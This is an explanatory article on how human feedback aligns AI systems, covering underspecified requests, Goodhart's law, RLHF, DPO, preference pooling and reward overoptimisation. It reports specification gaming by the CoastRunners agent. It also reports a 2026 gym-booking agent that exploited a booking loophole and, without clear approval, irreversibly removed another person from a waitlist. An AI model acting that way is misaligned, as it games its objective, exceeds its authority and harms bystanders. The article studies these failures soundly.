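# How human feedback and oversight keep AI systems aligned with what users want in open-ended tasks

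## Why open-ended requests are hard to specify

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them want. Much of it depends on human judgement. People compare a system's answers during training, write criteria for good work, answer the system's questions, correct it and check what it produces. Developers rely on this judgement because users rarely state everything they want in a request, and often cannot.

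A car owner might ask an AI assistant to "sell my old car for a good price this week". The owner hasn't specified the lowest acceptable price, what to tell buyers about the worn clutch, or whether the assistant may sign the contract of sale or should only bring back offers. The owner also hasn't said how to weigh speed against money. If a dealer offers $5,500 on Tuesday and a private buyer might pay $6,200 on Saturday, either choice fits the request, but the owner may care a great deal which one the assistant makes.

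### The parts of an AI agent

Such an assistant is built around a large language model, a program with billions of adjustable numbers that takes in text and gives each possible continuation a probability. Training adjusts those numbers over many examples or attempts so that the outputs do better on some measure. Researchers often call the model in training a policy because they treat it as a rule for responding to requests. Given a request x, the policy π gives each possible response y a probability π(y | x), and training shifts those probabilities.

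A model alone only produces text. It becomes an agent when it uses tools to act over many steps, such as searching listings, posting an advertisement and answering buyers' emails. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the tools, controls how much of the earlier correspondence the model receives, and runs each step. The principal is the person the agent acts for, in this case the owner. Economists have long studied the problems that arise when a principal cannot fully observe what an agent does.

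### Instruction and intent

User intent is what the user wants done, including limits and preferences that the instruction leaves unsaid. If an owner tells an agent to sell a vehicle for a good price within the week, the agent could follow that instruction to the letter by lying about the clutch.

The philosopher Iason Gabriel drew this distinction in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), and found a relatively clear consensus among technical researchers that nobody wants agents to take instructions extremely literally. He also thought that following expressed intentions might be inadequate, because an agent will meet situations for which its operator has formed no intention. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024) lists two further targets from the same debate: the preferences that a person's behaviour reveals, and values, meaning moral beliefs and principles.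 In the car sale, an agent that copied the owner's past behaviour might take the first offer because the owner always has, while one that followed moral principles would tell the buyer about the clutch even if the owner preferred silence.

A request is underspecified when it omits or leaves ambiguous something the agent needs to do the task as intended. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines underspecification by the query together with its context, so the same words can be enough in one setting but not in another. For example, a one-sentence request to sell a car may be all that a brother who helped sell the owner's last one needs. The definition is strict, though, because it counts a request as underspecified unless the available information determines a single sequence of actions. If the owner doesn't care which website carries the advertisement,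 the request is underspecified by this definition even though it omits nothing that matters.

*How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) reviews 198 papers on interactive AI systems to identify what each system's design assumed about details the user had not given. It distinguishes three kinds of gap. The first is harmless because the user is indifferent, as with the website, and any reasonable choice will do. In the second, the user has an answer in mind but has not conveyed it, as when the owner would never go below $5,000 but did not type the figure. In the third, the user cares but has no answer yet. The owner may not know whether $5,500 today is better than a chance of $6,200 on Saturday until the dealer is on the phone.

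The agent should handle each gap differently. It should pick a website itself but ask the owner for the minimum price. If the owner has no settled view on how much a day's delay is worth, asking may only get a number invented on the spot, so the agent would do better to bring a real offer and watch the reaction. Ram and colleagues found that current systems almost never distinguish a tentative preference from a firm commitment, so an agent may treat the invented number as binding.

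It can take several exchanges to tell whether someone has left out what they want or has not yet decided. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a manager asks a colleague to "look into" a client's account by Friday, and the colleague comes back with a risk analysis. The manager rejects it but cannot say what would have been right, then asks for a phone call to the client, and finally settles on a brief summary to take into a meeting. The manager had not yet decided what to ask for, so better wording would not have helped.

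### Tasks with an exact check

A sum has one right answer, which a calculator can confirm. Programmers check software with a test suite, a set of small programs that run the code and compare its output with the expected result. Everyone who runs these checks gets the same outcome, so developers can run them millions of times during training and reward a model for passing, without anyone reading its answers.

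The car sale is an open-ended task because many results would be acceptable and no automatic check can determine which is best. A program could confirm that the money arrived before Sunday, but whether the price was good depends on what other buyers would have offered and how much the owner minded waiting. Tasks with automatic checks can also be partly open-ended. A test suite covers only the behaviour its writers thought to test, so an app can pass every test and still be miserable to use.

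AI systems have advanced fastest on tasks whose results can be checked. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Its direct evidence is narrow so far. In the first results of the authors' own evaluation project, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers that leading agents had produced. Still, a widening gap is what one would expect if models are trained mostly on tasks that are easy to score.

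### Why nobody writes out the complete goal

Users can add detail to a request, but a prompt that fixed every detail of a picture might have to be as long as the picture's own data. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) compare this problem to the Borges story in which cartographers make a map so accurate that it grows to the size of the empire. Useful requests leave things out, and the skill is in choosing what to omit. Someone who asks for an image of a family at breakfast probably doesn't need to say what wood the table is made of, unless the image is for a furniture catalogue.

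Lawyers and economists know the same difficulty from contracts. A complete contract would specify what each party must do in every possible situation. According to *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025), the equivalent for a language model would be a correct action and a correct reward for every pairing of input and output, which is infeasible. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield concluded that designers should plan for mismatches between stated and real goals instead of treating them merely as errors. People who draft contracts already leave terms open, expecting either to renegotiate once they know more or to have a third party, such as a court, fill the gaps.

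People also find out what they want by looking at results, so length is only part of the problem. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often form preferences on the spot, from the options and trade-offs in front of them. *DimSteer* (2026) applies his point to writing with AI, where a writer may not know in advance that a message should be warmer or less deferential, but may realise it once someone points out that the message could vary in that way.

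In a study by Kim, Min and colleagues (2026), *Elicitive User Interfaces*, twelve people used a system that built small interactive pages for them and marked decisions it had made along the way, often with alternatives. Over 36 sessions, participants rated 169 preferences and reported that 63% had not been on their minds until they saw a mark. This figure is self-reported, and the marks may have created some of these preferences, since when participants acted on a preference at a mark, they chose an alternative the system had offered 79% of the time. Either way, participants could not have stated these preferences in their first request. In an earlier round with ten other people, Kim and colleagues also found that a polished result discouraged changes. One participant explained, "having already seen it, my thinking converged on it".

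Judging outputs is circular in the same way. Participants in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) needed criteria to grade a language model's outputs, but had to grade outputs to discover their criteria. The paper calls the resulting changes criteria drift. Some participants gave a bad grade only to stay consistent with their earlier ones, so their grades did not accurately reflect what they thought.

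People also leave out of their requests whatever seems too obvious to mention. An owner who asks for help selling something doesn't add "and do not sell it to two people at once". Human helpers know such limits from shared experience, and an owner who tried to list them all would end up with a request too long to be useful.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Someone who cannot fully state a goal can still measure a proxy, which is something close to the goal. The sale price is a proxy for a good sale, and an exam mark is a proxy for learning. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Among ordinary sellers, a high price usually does go with a sound car and a fair advertisement. But an agent that searches for anything that raises the price will also find methods that don't make the sale better, such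 as not mentioning a faulty clutch. The owner then gets a higher price but has to deal with an angry buyer a month later.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modelled a principal whose utility depends on L attributes of the world, U(s₁, …, s_L), and a proxy that covers only some of them. Because resources are limited, increasing the attributes in the proxy can use up what the others need. They derived the exact conditions under which optimising an incomplete proxy indefinitely drives the principal's utility arbitrarily low. The theorem covers indefinite optimisation, so it does not imply that every rough measure is harmful in moderate use. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also showed that the principal can do better by updating the proxy over time, which is a formal argument for keeping people involved after the work has begun. *Consequentialist Objectives and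 Catastrophe* (2026) surveys other research on the alternative of limiting how hard a system optimises.

The best-known early case comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent that OpenAI trained on the game by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training strengthens those that earn reward. Players understand that the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20% more than human players.

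DeepMind (2020) traced the fault to rewards for intermediate steps, which can change which behaviour is best. A known safeguard is potential-based reward, in which the designer gives every position a value, such as progress along the course, and rewards the agent by the change in value from one position to the next. If later rewards aren't discounted, the changes around a closed loop add up to zero, so circling earns nothing. But this only protects a goal that the designer has already stated correctly. It could have made the boat finish, but it wouldn't help an owner who cannot say what a good price is. OpenAI suggested having agents learn from human demonstrations and evaluations, and Clark and Amodei thought a very small amount of feedback might have stopped the circling.

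### A person's goal and an agent's means

The boat had a faulty score, but in August 2026 an agent went wrong on a request in plain English. An Australian man, identified in reports only as Andrew, was using an assistant to book gym classes. The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website* explains that the assistant was OpenClaw, open-source software built on Anthropic's model Claude. In the terms above, Claude was the model, OpenClaw supplied the harness and Andrew was the principal.

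Andrew's agent first found a way to book gym classes several weeks ahead, well past the gym's limit. He was fourth on the waitlist for another class and, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026), asked whether it was possible to move him to the top. The agent reported that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and that it had tested this by removing the person in first place from the waitlist. Australia's cyber security agency (ASD, 2026) noted that the agent could not reverse the removal and that Andrew had not explicitly approved it. The agency uses the term "specification gaming" for finding loopholes that technically meet an objective but conflict with the user's intention.

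The Next Web reports that Andrew asked the agent to move him up, while Schneier on Security reports that he asked only whether it could be done. If the second version is right, the agent mistook a question for an instruction. In both versions, someone else lost their place, and Andrew had not told the agent to avoid that, a limit few people would think to type. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* described the pattern across dozens of incidents: "humans defined the objective while the agents improvised the means". For *Understanding What Causes Autonomous AI Systems to Misbehave*, Poltorak interviewed researchers at Northeastern University about other incidents that summer, and they saw confusion about rules and no malice. The article compares this to a toddler who is told to tidy up and puts the tax documents in the bin. Confusion about rules seems a fair explanation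 of the gym case too.

### Where people can intervene

People can address the gap between what a user asks for and what they want at five points. Before training, developers choose what to reward and can have people write down what good work looks like. During training, people compare the model's responses, and developers train the model to give responses more like the ones people prefer. Decisions at these two stages affect every user's request, but the people who make them will never know about this car.

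Before the task starts, the agent can ask the owner for a minimum price, and the owner can withhold the authority to sign. While the agent works, the owner can refuse an offer, correct the advertisement, change the minimum or call off the sale. After the sale, the owner can judge the result, and developers may use that judgment to train the next model. The judgment will be based on partial evidence, since an owner who receives $5,900 doesn't know that another buyer would have paid $6,400.

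## Training a model on human comparisons

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents. It learns what car advertisements look like and how people haggle, but it has no particular tendency to do what a user asks. If a user types "write an advertisement for my car", the model may continue with a second request, because lists of requests also occur in documents. Developers therefore train it further. For tasks whose results can't be checked automatically, the most established method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers collect people's choices between responses, train a reward model to predict those choices, and then train the language model to give responses that the reward model scores highly.

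### The steps of RLHF

The usual method follows *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In the first stage, called supervised fine-tuning, paid workers known as labelers write good responses to sample requests as demonstrations, and developers train the model to imitate them. The resulting model answers requests fairly reliably.

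That model then writes several responses to each of many requests, and a labeler compares them. For example, one draft of a car advertisement might open with a joke but leave out the mileage, while another is dull but complete. If the labeler picks the dull one, the record contains only the request, the two drafts and the choice. OpenAI's labelers ranked four to nine responses at a time, which saved a lot of reading because ranking nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

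Developers train the reward model on these records. It is often a copy of the fine-tuned model with a new final layer that outputs a single score for a request and response. During reinforcement learning, the policy answers further requests, the reward model scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person reads these answers, so tens of thousands of human rankings can guide training on far more text than people could judge. Developers can also collect human choices between the new policy's responses and repeat the process. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that the team at Anthropic updated its reward models and policies about once a week with fresh feedback.

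### Why people compare instead of scoring

A labeler who scores advertisements out of ten must decide what a six means and apply that standard consistently, and another labeler may use a six to mean something different. Choosing the better of two drafts avoids both problems. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. They also tested whether models learn better from comparisons or scores, using a simulator's exact scores in place of human judgments. Comparisons worked much better on robot-control tasks, where the size of the rewards varied widely, but neither was consistently better on video games.

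Comparing is also easier than demonstrating. Most people can tell which of two advertisements they would rather use, even if they couldn't have written either. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats this as one of the main reasons the method works.

A choice between two responses carries little information. The preferred response may only be the less bad of two bad ones. Some developers ask labelers how strongly they prefer it, on a scale of five or eight points, but Lambert notes that they have often discarded the strength ratings and kept only the choice before training the reward model.

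### Turning choices into a reward

The reward model has to get from choices to numbers, and the standard bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person preferring response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

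Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

Developers fit the reward model by minimising a loss, a number that measures how badly it predicted the labelers' choices. For one pair the loss is

loss = −log P(chosen response preferred to rejected response)

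and training lowers its average over all the pairs. If the reward model puts the chosen response one point ahead, the loss is 0.31. If it puts that response one point behind, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores apart harder.

The model's predictions about which response people will prefer depend only on the difference between the responses' scores, so adding 100 to the score of every response to a request would change no prediction. A reward of 2 therefore means nothing by itself. OpenAI shifted InstructGPT's rewards so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero, but that choice of zero point was a convention.

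Using this model doesn't require believing that people carry such scores in their heads. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the model "deliberately minimal" and says it is useful because it gives a simple loss. The formula predicts almost no mistakes when one response is far better, but tired people sometimes press the wrong button however wide the gap. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time.

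### Raising the reward without moving too far

If training pursued the reward alone, the policy would put all its probability on whichever response scored highest, including responses that the reward model had scored too generously. The usual objective therefore charges the policy for moving away from the model it started as:

maximise: average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy and π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy assigns more probability to responses that the starting model rarely gave. The number β sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

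Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gave two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from settling on one way of answering, and it keeps responses close to the kind the reward model was trained on, where its scores are more likely to be right.

The best policy under this objective has an exact form, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive:

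π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Each response keeps its starting probability, multiplied by exp(r/β). Z(x) is whatever number makes the results add up to one.

Suppose the starting model gives only two replies to a request, with probability 0.5 each, and their rewards are 1 and 0. With β = 1, the multipliers are 2.72 and 1, so the better reply's probability rises to 2.72/3.72, or 0.73. With β = 0.2, the multipliers are 148 and 1, and its probability rises to 0.993.

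With β = 1, the best policy still gives the worse reply about a quarter of the time, because always giving the better one would add more penalty than reward. A policy that always gave the better reply would score 0.31, a reward of 1 minus a penalty of 0.69. The unchanged model would score 0.5, and the policy that gives the better reply 73% of the time scores 0.62.

The result depends on the starting probability as well as the reward. If the better reply had started at 1%, it would reach only 2.7% with β = 1, and 60% with β = 0.2. A response that the starting model would never give stays at zero probability whatever its reward, which is one reason developers prepare the demonstrations carefully.

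### How training approaches the best policy

The formula describes the best policy, but nobody can calculate it directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could possibly write. Developers work towards it by trial and error, with a family of methods called policy gradients. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, another chapter of the textbook, reduces them to one line:

change in the model's numbers ∝ advantage × (direction that makes this response more likely)

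The policy writes a response, and the advantage measures how much better or worse it was than expected. Training makes the response more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and repeats this process over thousands of batches or more.

The reinforcement learning methods differ mainly in how they estimate the expected reward and how they limit the amount each update changes the policy. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains an additional language model, the value model, to predict the reward. Training therefore runs four large models at once: the policy, the reward model, the value model and the frozen reference model.

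Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does not use a value model. The policy writes a group of responses to the same request, and the group's average reward serves as the expected reward. If four responses receive rewards of 3, 1, 1 and −1, the average is 1, so training makes the first response more likely and the last less likely, and leaves the middle two roughly unchanged. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the chipmaker Nvidia reports using GRPO with 128 requests per step and 16 responses to each.

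### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip both the separate reward model and the trial and error. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), starts from the formula for the best policy and solves it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term is the troublesome one, but it depends only on the request. Bradley-Terry uses only the gap between two responses to the same request, so the term cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing except the probabilities of the two responses under the policy and the starting model:

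loss = −log σ( β log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

Here y_w is the response the person chose, y_l is the one they rejected, and σ(z) is 1/(1 + exp(−z)). In the two-reply example, with β = 1, the replies' probabilities moved from 0.5 each to 0.73 and 0.27. We can recover the original gap in reward from these probabilities, because the logarithms of 0.73/0.5 and 0.27/0.5 differ by 1. The policy's probabilities now take the place of the reward model, which explains the paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*.

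DPO raises the probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones, with the largest changes when the policy ranks a pair in the wrong order. On summaries and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, it matched or outperformed PPO and was much simpler to run.

The equivalence holds for the ideal solution, but real training sets are finite. In its basic form, DPO learns from a fixed collection of pairs, often written by an earlier model, so the policy gets no feedback on the new responses it starts to produce. Lambert reports that preference data works best when the responses come from the model being trained or a closely related one. Teams that use DPO can partly address this by collecting new pairs between training rounds.

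### From backflips to InstructGPT

Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, brought the method to deep reinforcement learning in 2017, before anyone applied it to large language models. Their agents controlled simulated robots or played Atari games without seeing the score. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, watched pairs of clips lasting a second or two, and picked the better clip, usually within five seconds. With 700 choices, agents nearly matched ones trained on the true reward across eight robot tasks. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, which took 5,500 choices. The agent never beat the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On the driving game Enduro, it beat an agent trained by the same algorithm on the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

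The team also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which they had no reward function, with 900 comparisons in under an hour. The researchers made these comparisons themselves, so the result shows what attentive experts can do. The contractor results are a better guide to ordinary labelling.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" describes a test in which all the comparisons were collected at the start of training. The reward model captured only part of the goal. Some agents playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and repeated the same rally endlessly. The result matters for every later use of the method because it showed that feedback had to continue as the agent changed.

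Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to language, training models to summarize Reddit posts. An earlier OpenAI project had produced summaries that its labelers liked but its researchers did not. This time the researchers trained the labelers closely, answered their questions in a chat room and kept checking their choices, gathering 64,832 comparisons in all. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on these comparisons to the human-written originals 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger trained only by imitation.

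Labelers agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, and researchers agreed with each other on 73%. Random choices would agree on 50%. The researchers had defined what made a good summary, but they still disagreed on about a quarter of the pairs, so no reward model could have matched all their judgments. The trained models' lead came partly from writing longer summaries. Correcting for length reduced that lead by about five percentage points, although the largest model still won about 65% of the time.

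InstructGPT applied this method to requests customers typed into OpenAI's system, more than half of which were for open-ended writing or brainstorming. About 40 contractors produced demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts and comparisons for 33,000. Reinforcement learning used another 31,000 prompts without human labels. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few well-chosen examples. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Training the largest InstructGPT from GPT-3 took less than 2% of the computing needed to train GPT-3 itself.

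The labelers who supplied the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group who had supplied none agreed with each other 77.3% of the time and liked InstructGPT about as much, so the model probably had not just learned the quirks of the 40 people who trained it. However, both groups came through the same hiring firms, and neither had written the requests. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a labeler reading only the prompt may have misjudged what the customer wanted. The 85% win rate is therefore strong evidence that labelers found the answers more helpful, but somewhat weaker evidence that customers would.

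### Human preference data in 2025 and 2026

*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces how training pipelines have become more elaborate since InstructGPT. By 2024 several published recipes ran supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer to a maths problem or runs the code. In 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek centred the training of its reasoning model R1 on that last stage. In 2026 many labs began training separate specialists for areas such as maths, coding and agent work, then training one general model to match each specialist's word-by-word probabilities in that specialist's area. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), from Nvidia, describes a pipeline of this kind. In such a pipeline, people's preferences may reach the final model indirectly, through a specialist that learned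 from them.

Developers still use preference data for tasks where no program can check the answer. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), from the Chinese company StepFun, uses rule-based checkers and AI graders for logic, code and science questions. For the rest, it uses a reward model trained on preference pairs, which compares each response with a fixed reference answer. A few hard rules also apply, such as giving zero to any response with invented citations, however pleasant it is to read.

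Older reward models produce only a number, but many newer ones are generative, meaning that they write an assessment before giving a verdict. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the reward model reasons through the strengths and weaknesses of two responses, gives each a helpfulness score and then ranks them. The training run compares every pair of responses to a request, so 16 responses would need 120 comparisons. *Nemotron 3 Nano* cites several studies in which generative reward models generalised better than the older kind. The human judgements behind Nvidia's reward models come from HelpSteer3, a collection of annotators' preferences, and from Arena, a public website where visitors choose between two models' answers.

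Labs also still use human writing directly. *GLM-5* (2026), from another Chinese developer, combines rules with two kinds of reward model. It also uses responses by expert human writers as reference points for style, so that the model doesn't learn only from text that other models wrote.

AI feedback has replaced some human labelling. In this approach, called RLAIF, a language model makes the choices a human labeler would have made, as *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) explains. *Constitutional AI* (2022) made the idea well known. In that work, Anthropic kept human labels for helpfulness and used AI feedback, guided by written principles, for harmlessness.

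Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is not publicly known, and calls the collection of such data one of the most opaque parts of the field. Cost may partly explain why labs would look for substitutes for human data. Lambert describes a contract of around $500,000 as small. It might run for six weeks, with much of the early data wasted while the buyer and supplier work out the instructions. Many newcomers collect no human data and instead use an existing reward model or AI feedback, so they rely on preferences that somebody else collected or that another model imitates.

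### Whose preferences the reward averages

Ouyang and colleagues were open about whose preferences they had aligned InstructGPT to. The labelers were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. They followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers and worked on requests from OpenAI's customers, most of whom had come from a waiting list. The first people on that list were OpenAI employees, which biased the eventual group towards the company's own networks. InstructGPT tended to hedge on simple questions, and the researchers suspected this was partly because they had told labelers to reward intellectual humility.

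Most of the comparisons had only one labeller each, which saved money but hid disagreement. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes disagreement caused by label noise, where somebody slips or misreads, from disagreement caused by preference ambiguity, where both responses are good but suit different people. Collecting more labels corrects for noise, since slips average out, but doesn't resolve preference ambiguity. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research in which disagreement reflects ambiguous wording or a real difference in values, and notes that standard RLHF combines all of it into one score.

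The formulas above show how pooling comparisons favors the majority. Suppose 60% of people want a short answer to some question, 40% want a long one, and everyone is certain of their preference. Bradley-Terry fits this with a reward gap of 0.41, the same gap it would fit if each person chose the short answer 60% of the time. If a policy starts at even odds and is trained on this reward with β = 0.2, it will give the short answer 88% of the time, or 98% with β = 0.1. The 40% who want a long answer will rarely get one, even though the reward model predicted the vote perfectly. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the same effect as a systematic bias towards the majority.

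Developers can respond by changing how they combine people's preferences. MaxMin-RLHF, one of the methods that *Hidden Consensus* surveys, learns rewards for different groups and trains the policy to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. This protects a minority but leaves the majority somewhat less satisfied, and somebody has to decide which groups count. Ouyang and colleagues thought no single system could suit everyone at once and suggested models that can adapt to particular groups' preferences.

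### Rewards for individual users

Taken further, that suggestion leads to a reward for each person. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) sets out a simple version. The reward of a response for a person of type i is

r_i(x, y) = φ(x, y) · θ_i

where φ lists features of the response, such as its length or warmth, and θ_i lists how much that type of person cares about each. Everyone shares the features, and only the weights differ. For the split over short and long answers, one group would simply have a negative weight on length. The system then needs to estimate a handful of weights from a few of a new user's choices, which is far less work than training a reward model from scratch. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) lists several relatives of this approach, including some that treat each user as a mixture of a few typical ones. *Using Context Is Not Enough*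 proposes going a step further by briefly training the reward model itself on the new user's past choices.

So far the gains from personalisation look small for real users. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1,396 participants and 29,347 responses from PRISM, a public dataset in which people from many countries said what they valued in AI responses and then rated responses from 21 models. Adding personal information improved predictions of a participant's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what people like in general improved them by 1.11 points. They also cite a follow-up that re-recruited 530 of the participants two years later and found that fine-tuning on an individual's own data gave only marginal gains over pooled data.

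Chen and colleagues did find stable differences in what participants wanted, above all in how much they liked long answers. But the median participant had only six conversations, too few to estimate their individual preferences well. A company with months of someone's chats might do better, provided the person's tastes didn't change.

Success is also hard to measure. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), reward models trained to judge personalised responses reached a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings, where 1 is a perfect match. The trained annotators agreed only moderately with one another, and none of them was the user the response was meant for.

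In PRISM, the importance that participants gave to broad qualities such as factuality or creativity did not predict whether their ratings would reward text features meant to capture those qualities. Explicit requests were better predictors. Participants who had asked for shorter answers, even in an earlier conversation, gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who had asked for longer ones gave it more.

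## What goes wrong when a model is trained to win approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback can go wrong even when every step runs as designed. A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, so some of its scores are mistaken, and training steers the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates. Collecting more comparisons reduces this problem. But people also tend to favour answers that are long, that sound confident and that agree with them. A reward model that predicted those choices perfectly would still reward the wrong things, and more comparisons of the same kind would not help.

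### Why the highest scores are the least reliable

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The language model writes n responses to a request, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. If a model drafts 1,000 advertisements for a car, the winner is probably better than most. The reward model has probably also overrated it, because scoring errors in an advertisement's favour make it more likely to win.

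Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, worked out a simple case in which each score is the response's true quality plus unrelated random noise, and both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. A response that scores well above average is then better than average by only a fixed share of that lead:

share = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

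If the two variances are equal, an advertisement that scores 4 points above average will typically be only 2 points better than average. That is disappointing but not harmful, because advertisements with higher scores are still better on average.

Real reward models can do worse than this, because they are less reliable on responses unlike the ones people compared, and optimising hard against a reward model tends to produce them. Suppose most of the advertisements in the comparisons were flat and people preferred the livelier ones. The reward model may learn that livelier is always better, and the policy may end up writing every line in capitals.

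### The rise and fall of true quality

Measuring this effect with people would take far more judgments than most researchers can afford. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores, which they called gold, as the truth. They used it to pick the better response in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those choices. Finally, they optimised against each smaller model and measured how the gold score changed.

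They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n sampling the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to 5.9 for the best of 1,000 responses and 10.0 for the best of 60,000. Two formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the results, and this β is not the KL penalty of the same name. In best-of-n sampling, the gain at first grows roughly in proportion to d, and so to the square root of the divergence. The β term then slows the gain and reverses it. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gain would peak at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and fall to zero at d = 5. The smaller reward model's score keeps rising even as the gain falls, so a developer who watches only that score sees nothing wrong. Researchers call the falling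 part of the curve overoptimisation.

The team chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, before running the experiment up to n = 60,000. The formula still predicted the gold score well at the larger values, which is better evidence for it than fitting a curve to data already collected.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but going over the same ones four times changed nothing. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from the reward model than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, so a more capable policy did not overoptimise sooner, at least between those two sizes.

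Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to achieve a similar improvement, so a KL limit that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other. Later work found the same rise and fall with direct preference optimisation, so the problem remains even without a separate reward model.

### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. For M comparisons and a divergence budget K, meaning the largest KL divergence the developer allows, the attainable gain grows roughly as

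√min(log M, K)

The number of comparisons and the distance the policy can move from its starting point both limit how much a developer can gain from training. Increasing one gains nothing while the other is the tighter limit.

The proof treats a policy as something that picks one response from many whose true qualities are independent draws from a normal distribution with spread σ. Picking without any information yields average quality. Picking the best of n responses yields about σ√(2 log n) more than that when n is large, and costs at most log n in divergence. A budget of K therefore pays for a choice among roughly e^K responses, which gives a gain of about σ√(2K). To show that no cleverer use of the budget can do better, Aouad and colleagues prove that

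gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

for every positive number t. The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

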